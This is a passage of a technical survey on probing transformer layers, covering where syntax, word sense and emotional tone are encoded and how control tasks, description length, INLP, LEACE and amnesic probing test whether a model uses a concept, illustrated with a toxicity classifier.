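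These results suggest that the model encodes syntax and meaning in largely separate directions. The separation was less clear in the comparison of neighbours, where removing the syntax centroid noticeably lowered the paraphrase score, especially in the central layers. In those layers, the centroids accounted for at most about 40% of the squared length of the representations, so most of what the layers encode lay outside both. No sentence had more than ten words, so the experiment provides little evidence about long documents.

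These concepts emerge in a similar order during training. In Pythia-6.9B, a decoder whose developers published copies from different stages of pretraining, the syntax centroids captured up to half of the squared length very early, while the semantic centroids' share grew later. Li and Subramani found that inflection was already easy to read in the earliest copies of the same model, while word identity kept changing.

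### The senses of a word

"Bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. Both uses start from the same embedding, so a model can only distinguish them by context. Ambiguous words are therefore a good test of where a model determines a word's meaning.

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested Llama 2, a 32-layer decoder, on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. At each layer they computed the cosine similarity of the word's two hidden states, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity exceeded a threshold, which they set on separate examples, the answer was "same". Guessing scores 50% and people score 80%.

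In "the bank of the river", a decoder's hidden state for "bank" cannot reflect "river", because "river" comes later. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the word's hidden state from the second copy, where it could reflect the whole sentence.

Llama 2's accuracy on word sense peaked at 63.6% in layer 11 when the sentence was given once, and at 68.1% in layer 8 when it was repeated. BERT-large, an encoder with 24 layers, peaked at 71.0% in layer 22. Word sense was therefore clearest at 25% to 34% of the depth in Llama 2 and at 92% in BERT-large.

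The best layer in Llama 2 varied from 6 to 11, depending on whether the sentence appeared once or twice and whether Liu and colleagues first standardised the hidden states. Standardising raised accuracy in every case. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, summarise the result as a peak around layers 6 to 8, which is too narrow a range.

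They also tried a prompt that gives the sentence and ends with "means in one word" and a colon. The colon's hidden state gave their best Llama 2 accuracy, 72.7%, at layer 21, or 66% of the depth. At the colon, the model has to predict a word for the meaning of "bank", although the colon itself has no meaning to encode. Accuracy also rose towards the top layers when they used the token just before the target word in the repeated sentence. The upper layers evidently still encode word meaning, but most clearly at positions where the next prediction depends on it.

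*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports a similar depth for a larger version of Llama 2, using a lexical contribution ratio that falls as the senses of a word separate. In the 40-layer LLaMA-2-13B, the ratio was 0.911 at layer 0, 0.262 at layer 10 and 0.476 at layer 20, so the lowest reported value was also a quarter of the way up. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, the ratio was 0.360 at layer 15, or 42% of the depth.

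Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the cosine distance between an ambiguous word's hidden states in two sentences, which is larger when the states are less similar. The distance rose and then fell across the layers of three more decoders: GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28) and Qwen2.5-32B (64). In Qwen, the median distance was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle ones and 0.42 in the late ones. The change in Llama was much smaller, from 0.48 to 0.55 and back to 0.48. But the next-word predictions after the two uses grew increasingly different towards the top layers.

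Scott and colleagues tested whether the late layers still separated the two uses by copying the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other and letting the remaining layers run. After a swap in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most probable next words matched those of the sentence that supplied the state. A high match is expected there, because a decoder computes its prediction at a position from the last layer's state at that position. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. They gave a match of 66% to 79% for words with unrelated meanings, compared with 23% to 34% in the early layers.

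However, some of the sentence pairs have a weakness. One pair contrasts "The bank of the river was muddy" with "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In both sentences the clues come after "bank", and a decoder cannot use later words when it represents "bank", so the measured distance must partly come from the different words before it. A control experiment in Llama with reordered sentences gave much smaller distances, but each of those pairs contained the same words in a different order. The control therefore ruled out an effect of position alone, but not an effect of different neighbouring words.

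### Frequency, concreteness and emotional tone

Some properties of a word, such as whether it is pleasant or unpleasant, can matter more to a toxicity classifier than its dictionary sense. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, collected 58 such properties, most of them from people's ratings or reaction times. They trained linear probes to predict these properties from the hidden states of five encoders with 24 layers each and five decoders with 24 to 64 layers.

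Word frequency and similar properties peaked early in both model families, while concreteness, emotional tone and social meaning peaked later. The exact peaks differed between models, but the properties peaked in a similar order. Every pair of models correlated positively, most strongly within the same family.

The best layer was never the last one. In decoders, under 1% of the best layers were in the top fifth of the network, compared with 7% in encoders. The encoder figure rose to 30% when Tikhomirova and Wulff used plain probe scores instead of subtracting the scores for shuffled ratings, so the choice of measure can greatly shift where a peak appears.

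The choice of context can also change the layer at which scores peak. Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted each word's hidden states in three ways: from the word alone, from a fixed question about its meaning, and as an average over 50 sentences. Scores peaked in later layers when the word was alone. With context, they varied less across layers, staying at 80% to 90% of the maximum over much of the network. The differences between extraction methods were about as large as those between models. The relative order of the properties is therefore better supported than any particular depth for emotional tone.

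### Shared words in deep layers

If the layers gradually replaced wording with meaning, two sentences with the same meaning should end up close together however they are worded. Rizwan and colleagues tested this with groups of three texts: an original, a paraphrase and a distractor that reuses most of the original's words but changes the meaning. For example, the original might be "A black dog chases a white cat", the paraphrase "A white cat flees from a black dog" and the distractor "A white dog chases a black cat". A layer passes if it places the original and the paraphrase closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

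Errors caused by shared words occurred throughout the networks, though less often in the later layers. Versions of Llama and Gemma trained to follow requests (instruction tuning) behaved much like the original versions up to about the middle layer, then improved faster. The embedding models were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing, but did much worse when it changed only a property, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who does what to whom.

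A polite comment and an insult can also share nearly all their words, so a classifier that relies on these representations could confuse them.

The middle layers provide the most direct evidence against a smooth exchange of word information for meaning. Rizwan and colleagues tested text representations from every layer on a standard set of tasks, including classification and search. On most types of task, performance first rose with depth, then stagnated or fell about 40% to 60% of the way through the network, and then rose again. Token identity was hardest to recover in roughly the same region, so the loss of information about words did not bring a gain in meaning there. Clustering and reranking showed no such dip in performance.

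Performance usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the final one. This seems to conflict only partly with the central peak Acevedo and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3, because their paraphrase score stayed high until almost the end. They also found a dip after the early rise in Gemma3-12B, and Gemma 3 is one of the models Rizwan and colleagues tested. The remaining disagreement may come from the tests, since a paraphrase is easier to pick out among unrelated sentences than beside a distractor that shares most of its words.

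### Encoders, decoders and the training objective

The table brings these results together. Depth is a share of the total number of layers where the measurements allow it.

| Concept | Models | Where it is clearest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary form of a word | encoders and decoders | near the input, then falling | Li and Subramani |
| Inflection | encoders and decoders | no clear peak | Li and Subramani |
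| Exact token | decoders | near the input; lowest around 50% | Rizwan and colleagues |
| Sentence syntax | decoders | high at all depths | Acevedo and colleagues |
| Sentence meaning | decoders | central layers | Acevedo and colleagues |
| Word sense, at the word | Llama 2 (decoder) | 25–34% | Liu and colleagues |
| Word sense, at the end of a prompt | Llama 2 (decoder) | 66% | Liu and colleagues |
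| Word sense, at the word | BERT-large (encoder) | 92% | Liu and colleagues |
| Emotional tone of a word | encoders and decoders | later than frequency, rarely in the top fifth | Tikhomirova and Wulff |

The two families differ most in how they encode word sense, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the pretraining task. BERT learns to restore a hidden word at that word's own position, so its upper layers still have to encode which word belongs there. A decoder learns to predict the next word instead. After "She walked along the bank", its top layer at "bank" has to give high probability to continuations such as "of" or "and", and the sense of "bank" matters only as far as it affects that prediction.

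This explanation fits with *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), which reports that a decoder's early layers favour frequent words as first guesses and its later layers revise those guesses as more context becomes available. A layer near the output can therefore be very useful for predicting the next word but less useful for identifying the sense of the current one.

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise relations between words, such as synonymy and part-of relations, and found a related difference. The form of the words tended to matter more in the decoder they tested, while context tended to matter more in the models trained to fill gaps in text.

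Encoders also have to return to words in their top layers. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) examines what RoBERTa would predict if each layer were the last, and counts how many of the top predictions are real words. The share was high in the bottom layers, fell to a minimum at layers 6 to 8, where the predictions included rare strings of letters and punctuation, and then rose again. This agrees with De Vries and colleagues' suggestion that BERT's last layers convert general features back into particular words.

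Encoders can also differ from each other. ELECTRA has the same number of layers as BERT-base, but it is trained to spot words that another model has replaced. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, ELECTRA's lexical ratio fell to 0.250 at layer 6 and rose to 0.542 at layer 11, while BERT's had fallen to 0.209 at layer 11. Since both are encoders, the training task more likely explains this difference than the direction of attention between tokens. Marques and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Skean and others, which also found that the training objective affects whether the best representations lie in the middle layers or are spread across all of them.

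None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training objective. Llama 2 is much larger than BERT-large and was trained on far more text, and either difference could shift a peak. A cleaner experiment would be to train the same architecture on the same text, once with each objective.

### What a count of probing studies can show

In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, up to July 2025. Of the 147 probing studies whose outcomes they classified, 85% recovered syntactic information, and the rest had mixed or negative results. Only 56 studies contained enough information to say where in the model probing worked best, which was most often in the middle layers.

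The 85% is the share of studies that clearly succeeded, not the accuracy of a probe or the probability that a given model encodes syntax. It also depends on which results researchers publish. About 125 studies clearly succeeded and about 22 did not. If two out of every three studies without a clear success had gone unpublished, there would have been 66 of them in total, and the success rate would have been 125 out of 191, or about 65%. Nobody knows how many studies went unpublished, but even under this strong assumption most studies would have succeeded. Graichen and colleagues accept that publication habits may have raised the figure and still conclude that the models encode a good deal of syntax.

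The count is stronger evidence about BERT than about models in general, because many of the studies examined the same models. BERT alone accounts for 30% of all the results in the review, and BERT and its variants account for 58%. English is the only language in 69% of the articles. Only 13% of the studies compared encoders with decoders, and work on probing declined after 2022, just as decoders were becoming more common.

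The finding about middle layers has the same bias towards BERT, and Graichen and colleagues note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places. Most of the studies describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers without claiming that it is absent elsewhere, so the count is compatible with the DeepSeek-V3 result, where syntax is clear at every depth.

The probes' success rate hardly varied between kinds of syntax either, although the models' ability to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences varied considerably.

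## Whether a concept that can be read from a layer is used

Suppose a probe on layer 8 of a toxicity classifier identifies insults with 90% accuracy. The probe may have learned to spot insults from a handful of words, and even if the layer does encode the concept of an insult, the classifier's label may not depend on it. Researchers use control experiments to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They test whether the output depends on a concept by removing it from the hidden states and seeing what changes.

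### Control tasks and selectivity

Li and Subramani's random labels for word forms are a version of the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random. If "dog" got the tag "adverb", every "dog" in the data was labelled an adverb. The model cannot have learned these random labels in pretraining.

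ELMo is a 2018 language model with an embedding layer and two layers above it. A linear probe on layer 1 predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the randomly assigned labels correctly. Its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was 26.0 percentage points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units did about as well on the real tags (97.3%) but much better on the random labels (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

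Shrinking the network to 10 hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to keep probes simple, but it did not reliably help.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from layer 1 than from layer 2 (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at layer 2 (31.4 points against 26.0). Most words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe that recognises the word can often guess its tag. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 scores higher because words are easier to recognise there, not because it encodes parts of speech better.

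A control task detects only the shortcut it is designed to test for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed the controls in all 50 cases. For an insult probe, the obvious shortcut is profanity, and a similar control would shuffle the insult labels among comments that contain the same swear word.

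### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the effort needed to reach a probe's accuracy. Suppose Alice has a set of hidden states with their labels, while Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice has to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, a label to which the probe gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to send. A label with probability 0.9 takes 0.15 bits and one with probability 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, so a good probe keeps the message short. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the message needs more bits to make up for that.

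In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on this block and use them to encode the next one. After each block they retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

L = t × log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first i blocks.

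Suppose Alice sends the labels of 1,000 comments, each "insult" or "no insult", in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The first block takes 100 bits. If the first probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.8, the second block takes 97 bits. If the next probe gives 0.95, the last block takes 44 bits, for a total of 241. With a different layer, the first probe might reach only 0.6 and the next again 0.95. Both layers end with equally good probes, but the second layer requires 365 bits because its probe learned more slowly.

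Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well and saves bits on weights that need little precision. The two codes gave similar results. The table shows the length of the online code for a neural probe on ELMo, in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real tags | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
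| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real tags, but the code for the random labels was much longer. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Training the probe from a different random starting point reversed the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by code length.

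Layer 1 scores better than layer 2 on parts of speech by code length, but worse by selectivity. The two measures disagree because selectivity subtracts the score on random labels, so a layer gains selectivity when its words become harder to recognise, even if its tags become no easier to read. Higher selectivity makes it less likely that a probe relied on word identity, but it doesn't measure how well a layer encodes a concept.

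### How strong a probe should be

Hewitt and Liang prefer probes that cannot memorise much. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite: researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which a hidden state R reduces the uncertainty about a label T:

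I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the average number of bits Alice needs per label when she uses a probe's predictions is an upper limit for it. The hidden state's information about the label is therefore at least H(T) minus that number, apart from sampling error.

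For English parts of speech in multilingual BERT, the entropy of the tags, H(T), was 3.61 bits and the probe's cross-entropy loss was 0.23 bits, so the hidden states contain at least 3.38 bits about the tag. A weaker probe with a loss of 0.60 bits would have established only 3.01 bits for the same hidden states. On this definition, a weak probe only gives a poorer estimate. The definition also removes the distinction between a probe that has learned the task and a hidden state that encodes the concept, because a probe can predict a label only from information the hidden state contains.

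Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. A lookup table solves it perfectly for every word in the training data, so ranking probes by selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to bar probes from memorising, since people also learn words that way.

Hewitt and Liang's neural probe tended to label "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, probably because of the final *-s*. Their linear probe made this mistake less often, which they took as a sign that a strong probe may combine cues in a way that misrepresents the model. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the neural probe made fewer errors overall, so the linear probe would mislead a researcher more often.

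*Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from what the probe itself learns. Its prompt-based method scored 74.48% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on real tags, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method learns little on its own.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by the argument from mutual information, hidden states contain the same information about grammar as the sentence itself, as long as no two sentences produce exactly the same states. This is awkward for probing, because a perfect probe with access to all the tokens would get the same score on every layer, and that score would describe English rather than BERT.

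They therefore compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of H(T). For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in all eleven, with the largest gain, 12%, in English. In some languages the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's hidden states also identify the word, so even these strong probes fell short of the limit.

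Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract a concept, but they do not propose a way to measure this. Code length is one possible measure because it reflects both the probe's final quality and the effort needed to reach it.

The disagreement leads to different advice on how to probe a layer. Hewitt and Liang recommend using a linear or very small probe and reporting its selectivity alongside its accuracy. Pimentel and colleagues recommend training many large probes, keeping the best and comparing it with one given only the words. Voita and Titov accept an ordinary probe but recommend reporting the code length.

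The best choice of probe may depend on the layer. The classification head is usually linear, so a linear probe on the final [CLS] representation tests for information that the head could use directly. After layer 5 of a 12-layer model, seven more layers can transform the hidden states nonlinearly, so a linear probe at layer 5 could miss a concept that those later layers use.

### Properties that a task does not need

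None of these measures shows that a model uses a concept. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on tasks for which a concept was useless. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected 69,652 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model choose between the three answers.

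Researchers trained models on sentence pairs that were all in the past tense, so the models did not need to distinguish tenses. They then probed the models' sentence representations for tense and compared the results with those of models trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. For a BiLSTM, a type of network common before transformers, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject was singular or plural, and did the same for the object. In twelve comparisons between models, removing the need for the concept never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. The probe could not have memorised the verbs or nouns, since those in the test sentences did not occur in its training data.

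Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that all these models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random embeddings instead, the BiLSTM's tense score fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance.

A program selected the past-tense sentences, and its labels matched the probing benchmark's in only 89% of cases, so the training data probably still contained some sentences in other tenses. These few sentences probably don't explain why the scores were so close to those of ordinary training. The experiment did not include transformers, but the effect should be at least as strong in BERT, because its pretraining supplies far more than word embeddings do.

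### Removing a concept by repeated projection

A removal experiment erases a concept from the hidden states and then runs the rest of the model as usual. The most common method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020).

A researcher first trains a linear probe for the concept. She removes from each hidden state *x* the part that lies along the probe's direction, with the same projection formula that Acevedo and colleagues used for their centroids. She then trains a new probe on the changed hidden states, removes its direction as well, and continues until a linear probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common label. Each step multiplies the hidden state by a projection matrix P, so the result after m steps is

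g(x) = Pₘ … P₂ P₁ x

With more than two labels, each probe has one direction per label, and a step removes all of them.

The two-dimensional example with two insults and their polite versions shows why one step may not be enough. The insults are at (3, 4) and (5, 2), and their polite versions are at (1, 2) and (3, 0). If the probe's direction is (1, 1), one projection moves the first insult and its polite version to (−0.5, 0.5), and the second pair to (1.5, −1.5). Before the projection, a head that adds the two coordinates gives the insults 7 and the polite comments 3. Afterwards, it gives every comment 0. A head that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives the same scores as before, because it never used the direction (1, 1).

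But the direction (2, 1) separates the original comments just as well, so training could produce that probe instead. Removing (2, 1) leaves the comments on a line in the order polite, insult, polite, insult. A new probe can still get three of the four right, so INLP takes a second step. The comments have only two dimensions, so this step deletes everything, and both heads fail.

Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, but the same problem arises. As *Shielded Representations* (2023) notes, each projection moves the hidden state closer to zero, and after enough projections nothing is left.

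### What BERT uses to predict a word

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which concepts BERT-base needs to predict words. They removed each concept from the last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the correct word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy was 94% before any removal.

The first control was to remove the same number of random directions. The second was to add the true label of the removed concept back to the hidden states and retrain the output step. If this restores accuracy, losing that concept is enough to explain the damage. All figures below are percentages, except the number of directions.

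| Concept | Directions removed (of 768) | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, concept removed | Word accuracy, label added back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
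| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The 12 parts of speech and the phrase boundaries show the clearest contrast. Probes could read both well, but removing the parts of speech lowered word accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions, while removing phrase boundaries did no harm. Across the six concepts, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between the probe's accuracy and the damage from removing the concept, although six cases are too few to rule one out.

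Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, so the drop is only weak evidence that BERT uses the concept. In a second experiment, which hid the word from BERT, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal. By the paper's own rule, equal accuracy is no evidence that BERT uses the concept, but it isn't evidence against use either, because so little of the hidden state remained.

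In the same experiment with hidden words, removing information about the 12 parts of speech affected some kinds of word far more than others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% for conjunctions and from 82% to 17% for determiners, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. After the removal, BERT sometimes predicted "rotate" where it had predicted "and". Part of speech narrows the options to a few words when the gap needs a conjunction, but still leaves thousands when it needs a noun.

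### Removal from earlier layers

Elazar and colleagues also removed concepts from one layer at a time and let the later layers process the result. When the word was visible, removing the 12 parts of speech reduced performance most at layer 11, by 41 points more than random removal did. When the word was hidden, removal had the largest effect at layer 12 and around layer 3, although probes read parts of speech well only towards the top. The layer where a concept is easiest to read can therefore differ from the layer where the model depends on it most.

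Phrase boundaries seemed useless at the last layer, but removing them from layers 5 to 7 reduced accuracy when the word was masked. BERT may use them in its middle layers but not afterwards. Similarly, an experiment that removes a concept only from the final [CLS] representation could fail to detect that earlier layers use it.

Later layers can also recover a concept that INLP removes, because INLP stops linear probes from reading the concept at one layer but leaves nonlinear traces that the next layers can make readable again. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than usual. If removing a concept from an early layer has no effect, later layers may have recovered it.

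### Removal in one step

INLP may remove many more directions than it needs to. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) computes the average hidden state for each of two labels and removes only the direction between the averages. For gender in word embeddings, this single projection blocked linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the similarities between other words less. However, INLP did better on one test of gender associations.

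LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, extends this idea to any number of labels. It relies on a mathematical result: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every label has the same average hidden state. Among all linear edits with this effect, LEACE makes the one that changes the hidden states least, measured by average squared distance. The edit has a closed form, meaning that a formula gives it directly, without training a series of probes:

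r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all hidden states. The matrix W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. P selects the directions in which the average hidden state differs between labels after rescaling, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

For the four comments, μ is (3, 2) and the data vary equally in every direction, so W makes no difference. The average insult is at (4, 3) and the average polite comment is at (2, 1). LEACE moves (3, 4) and (1, 2) to (2, 3), halfway between them, and moves the other pair to (4, 1). A head that adds the two numbers now gives 5 for every comment, but a head that subtracts them gives the same outputs as before.

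For a concept with 12 labels, LEACE removes at most 11 directions, whereas INLP removed 264 in Elazar and colleagues' experiment. Removing fewer directions causes much less of the general damage that random-direction controls are meant to detect. Belrose and colleagues also apply LEACE at every layer in turn to keep later layers from rebuilding the concept. Like INLP, LEACE is guaranteed to hide a concept only from linear classifiers.

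### Removal can damage related concepts

Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that removing a probe's direction is an unreliable way to remove a concept. They proved that a trained probe will probably use correlated features as well, even if the concept has its own features in the hidden state and these alone would allow perfect predictions. Removing the probe's direction then damages the correlated features and may leave part of the concept behind.

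Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 if the comment insults somebody, and the second is 1 if it contains a swear word. Insults in the training data usually contain swear words, so the insult probe weights both numbers equally, and its direction is (1, 1). Removing this direction moves a profane insult, (1, 1), and a clean, polite comment, (0, 0), to the same point, (0, 0). A toxicity classifier that uses only the second number can then no longer distinguish the two comments, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that it relied on insult.

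Removing random directions as a control would not reveal this error. In a space with 768 dimensions, a random direction is unlikely to line up with profanity, so removing it would leave the classifier almost intact. The control can rule out that any removal of the same size would do the same damage, but not that the original removal removed the wrong concept.

Adding the label back doesn't always help either. If the researcher gives the head the true insult label as a third number and retrains it, the head can recover the swear-word number exactly by subtracting twice the first remaining number from the insult label. Accuracy then returns to normal, so the removal appears to have been specific to insult. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may rely on correlated features and advise caution about causal conclusions.

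LEACE has the same weakness if insults and swear words often occur together in its data, because the averages for insulting and polite comments then differ in both numbers. A better remedy is to balance the data so that there are as many insults as polite comments among the texts with swear words, and likewise among those without. The averages then differ only in the first number. This works only for correlated concepts that the researcher has thought of and labelled.

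CausaLM, by Feder and colleagues, also requires the researcher to name the related concepts. It trains the language model further so that the model gets worse at predicting the concept under study but can still predict a related concept that should remain. The researcher then trains one classifier on the original model and one on the changed model, and estimates the concept's effect from the difference between their predictions. Elazar and colleagues chose not to use this kind of adversarial training because it alters the model they wanted to study and because earlier work had found that it leaves some of the information in place. Later researchers compared CausaLM with INLP and TCAV on texts for which the true effects were known.

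### Syntax that a model encodes but does not apply

A model can also encode the information needed to answer a question and still give the wrong answer. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested this with sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is supposed to leave in the first sentence, and John in the second. Choosing the noun nearest to "leave" gives the right answer for "told" but not for "promised".

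They gave seven decoders 48 sentences of this kind in English, Chinese and German, half of them like the "promised" example. For each sentence, they compared the name the model preferred as an answer with what a linear probe could read from the model's hidden states. On the "promised" type, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered 25% of the questions correctly, while the best probe reached 90%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model tended to prefer the wrong name, as it would if it chose the nearest noun.

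Qwen3-14B, a larger model, chose the right paraphrase for 96% of the "told" type but only 58% of the "promised" type, even though its best probe was perfect on both.

The sample is small, and the probe scores are the best across all layers and several combinations of tokens. With 24 sentences of the "promised" type, a probe that guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least 18 (75%) right. If 100 independent probes guess, the chance that at least one scores this high is about two in three. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias. It could explain a best score of 75%, but is unlikely to explain one of 90% or 100%.

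The effect of instruction tuning varied by model. In Qwen3-0.6B, it reduced the accuracy of the answers by 14% and that of the best probe by 11%. In Llama-3.2-1B, it reduced answer accuracy by 11% and probe accuracy by 23%. The gap between probe and answer accuracy, and its causes, can therefore differ between models.

### Predicting hidden states from concepts

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual direction of probing with what they call an encoding probe. They describe each word by a set of known features and train a linear regression to predict the model's hidden state from them. The error measure is the unexplained variance:

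UV = SS(residual) / SS(total) = 1 − R²

SS(residual) is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and SS(total) is the same sum when the prediction is always the average hidden state. The researcher then leaves out one group of features and retrains the regression. If UV is 0.60 with all features, 0.63 without syntax and 0.75 without word identity, syntax contributes 0.03 beyond the other features and word identity contributes 0.15. Accuracy scores from two ordinary probes cannot be compared this way, because one concept may be easier to predict than the other.

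For BERT, Shen and colleagues represented words with fastText and syntax with features including part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the syntax tree. Leaving out either group increased the error at every layer, and leaving out the words increased it more. BERT's hidden states therefore reflect syntax beyond what the words alone can explain, which an ordinary part-of-speech probe cannot establish. Shen and colleagues warn that the size of a feature group affects its measured contribution, so the larger effect of words may partly reflect the richness of the fastText features.

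Their clearest example of a difference between the two kinds of probe comes from wav2vec2, a speech model they fine-tuned to recognise who is speaking. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from the model's top layers with better than baseline accuracy. But leaving the sounds out of the encoding probe hardly changed the error for those layers, while leaving out the speaker's identity raised UV almost to 1. After fine-tuning, the top layers represented almost nothing but the speaker, though they kept enough information about the sounds for an ordinary probe to detect.

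A concept that accounts for only a small share of the variance can still determine the label if the classification head gives a large weight to its direction. The encoding probe does not test for this effect because it measures the hidden states without changing them.

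## What training for classification changes in the layers

Most probing results come from pretrained models, but a moderation service runs a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning changes all of BERT's weights, so results from the pretrained layers may no longer hold for the classifier. Shen and colleagues' speech model is an extreme case. Researchers measure how much the layers change by probing the same model before and after fine-tuning.

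### Probing the same model twice

To see what fine-tuning changes, researchers compare a pretrained model with a copy fine-tuned for a task such as recognising sentiment. They run the same sentences through both models and train a new probe of the same design on every layer of each. If the part-of-speech probe scores 95% at layer 11 of the pretrained model and 80% at layer 11 of the fine-tuned one, they attribute the 15-point drop to fine-tuning, because everything else is the same.

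A one-point change in score in a single run means little because it can arise by chance. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020), Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues found that scores varied by about 0.5 points between runs of the same probe and by 0.7 points between fine-tuning runs from the same starting point.

A larger drop in a probe's score can mean that the information is gone or that it has moved to other directions in the hidden states. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) helps separate these cases by applying both old probes, trained on pretrained BERT, and new probes, trained on the fine-tuned model, to the fine-tuned hidden states. The top layers changed strongly, especially as measured by the old probes, but the new probes still worked reasonably well. After fine-tuning for part-of-speech tagging,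 a new probe for the semantic classes of words scored 0.735 at layer 11, 0.1 lower than before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had evidently moved some of the information without erasing it.

### Gains and losses from question answering

*How Does BERT Answer Questions?* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared pretrained BERT with versions fine-tuned on three question-answering datasets. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and bAbI consists of artificial puzzles with a vocabulary of 230 words. HotpotQA requires a model to combine facts from several places in a text.

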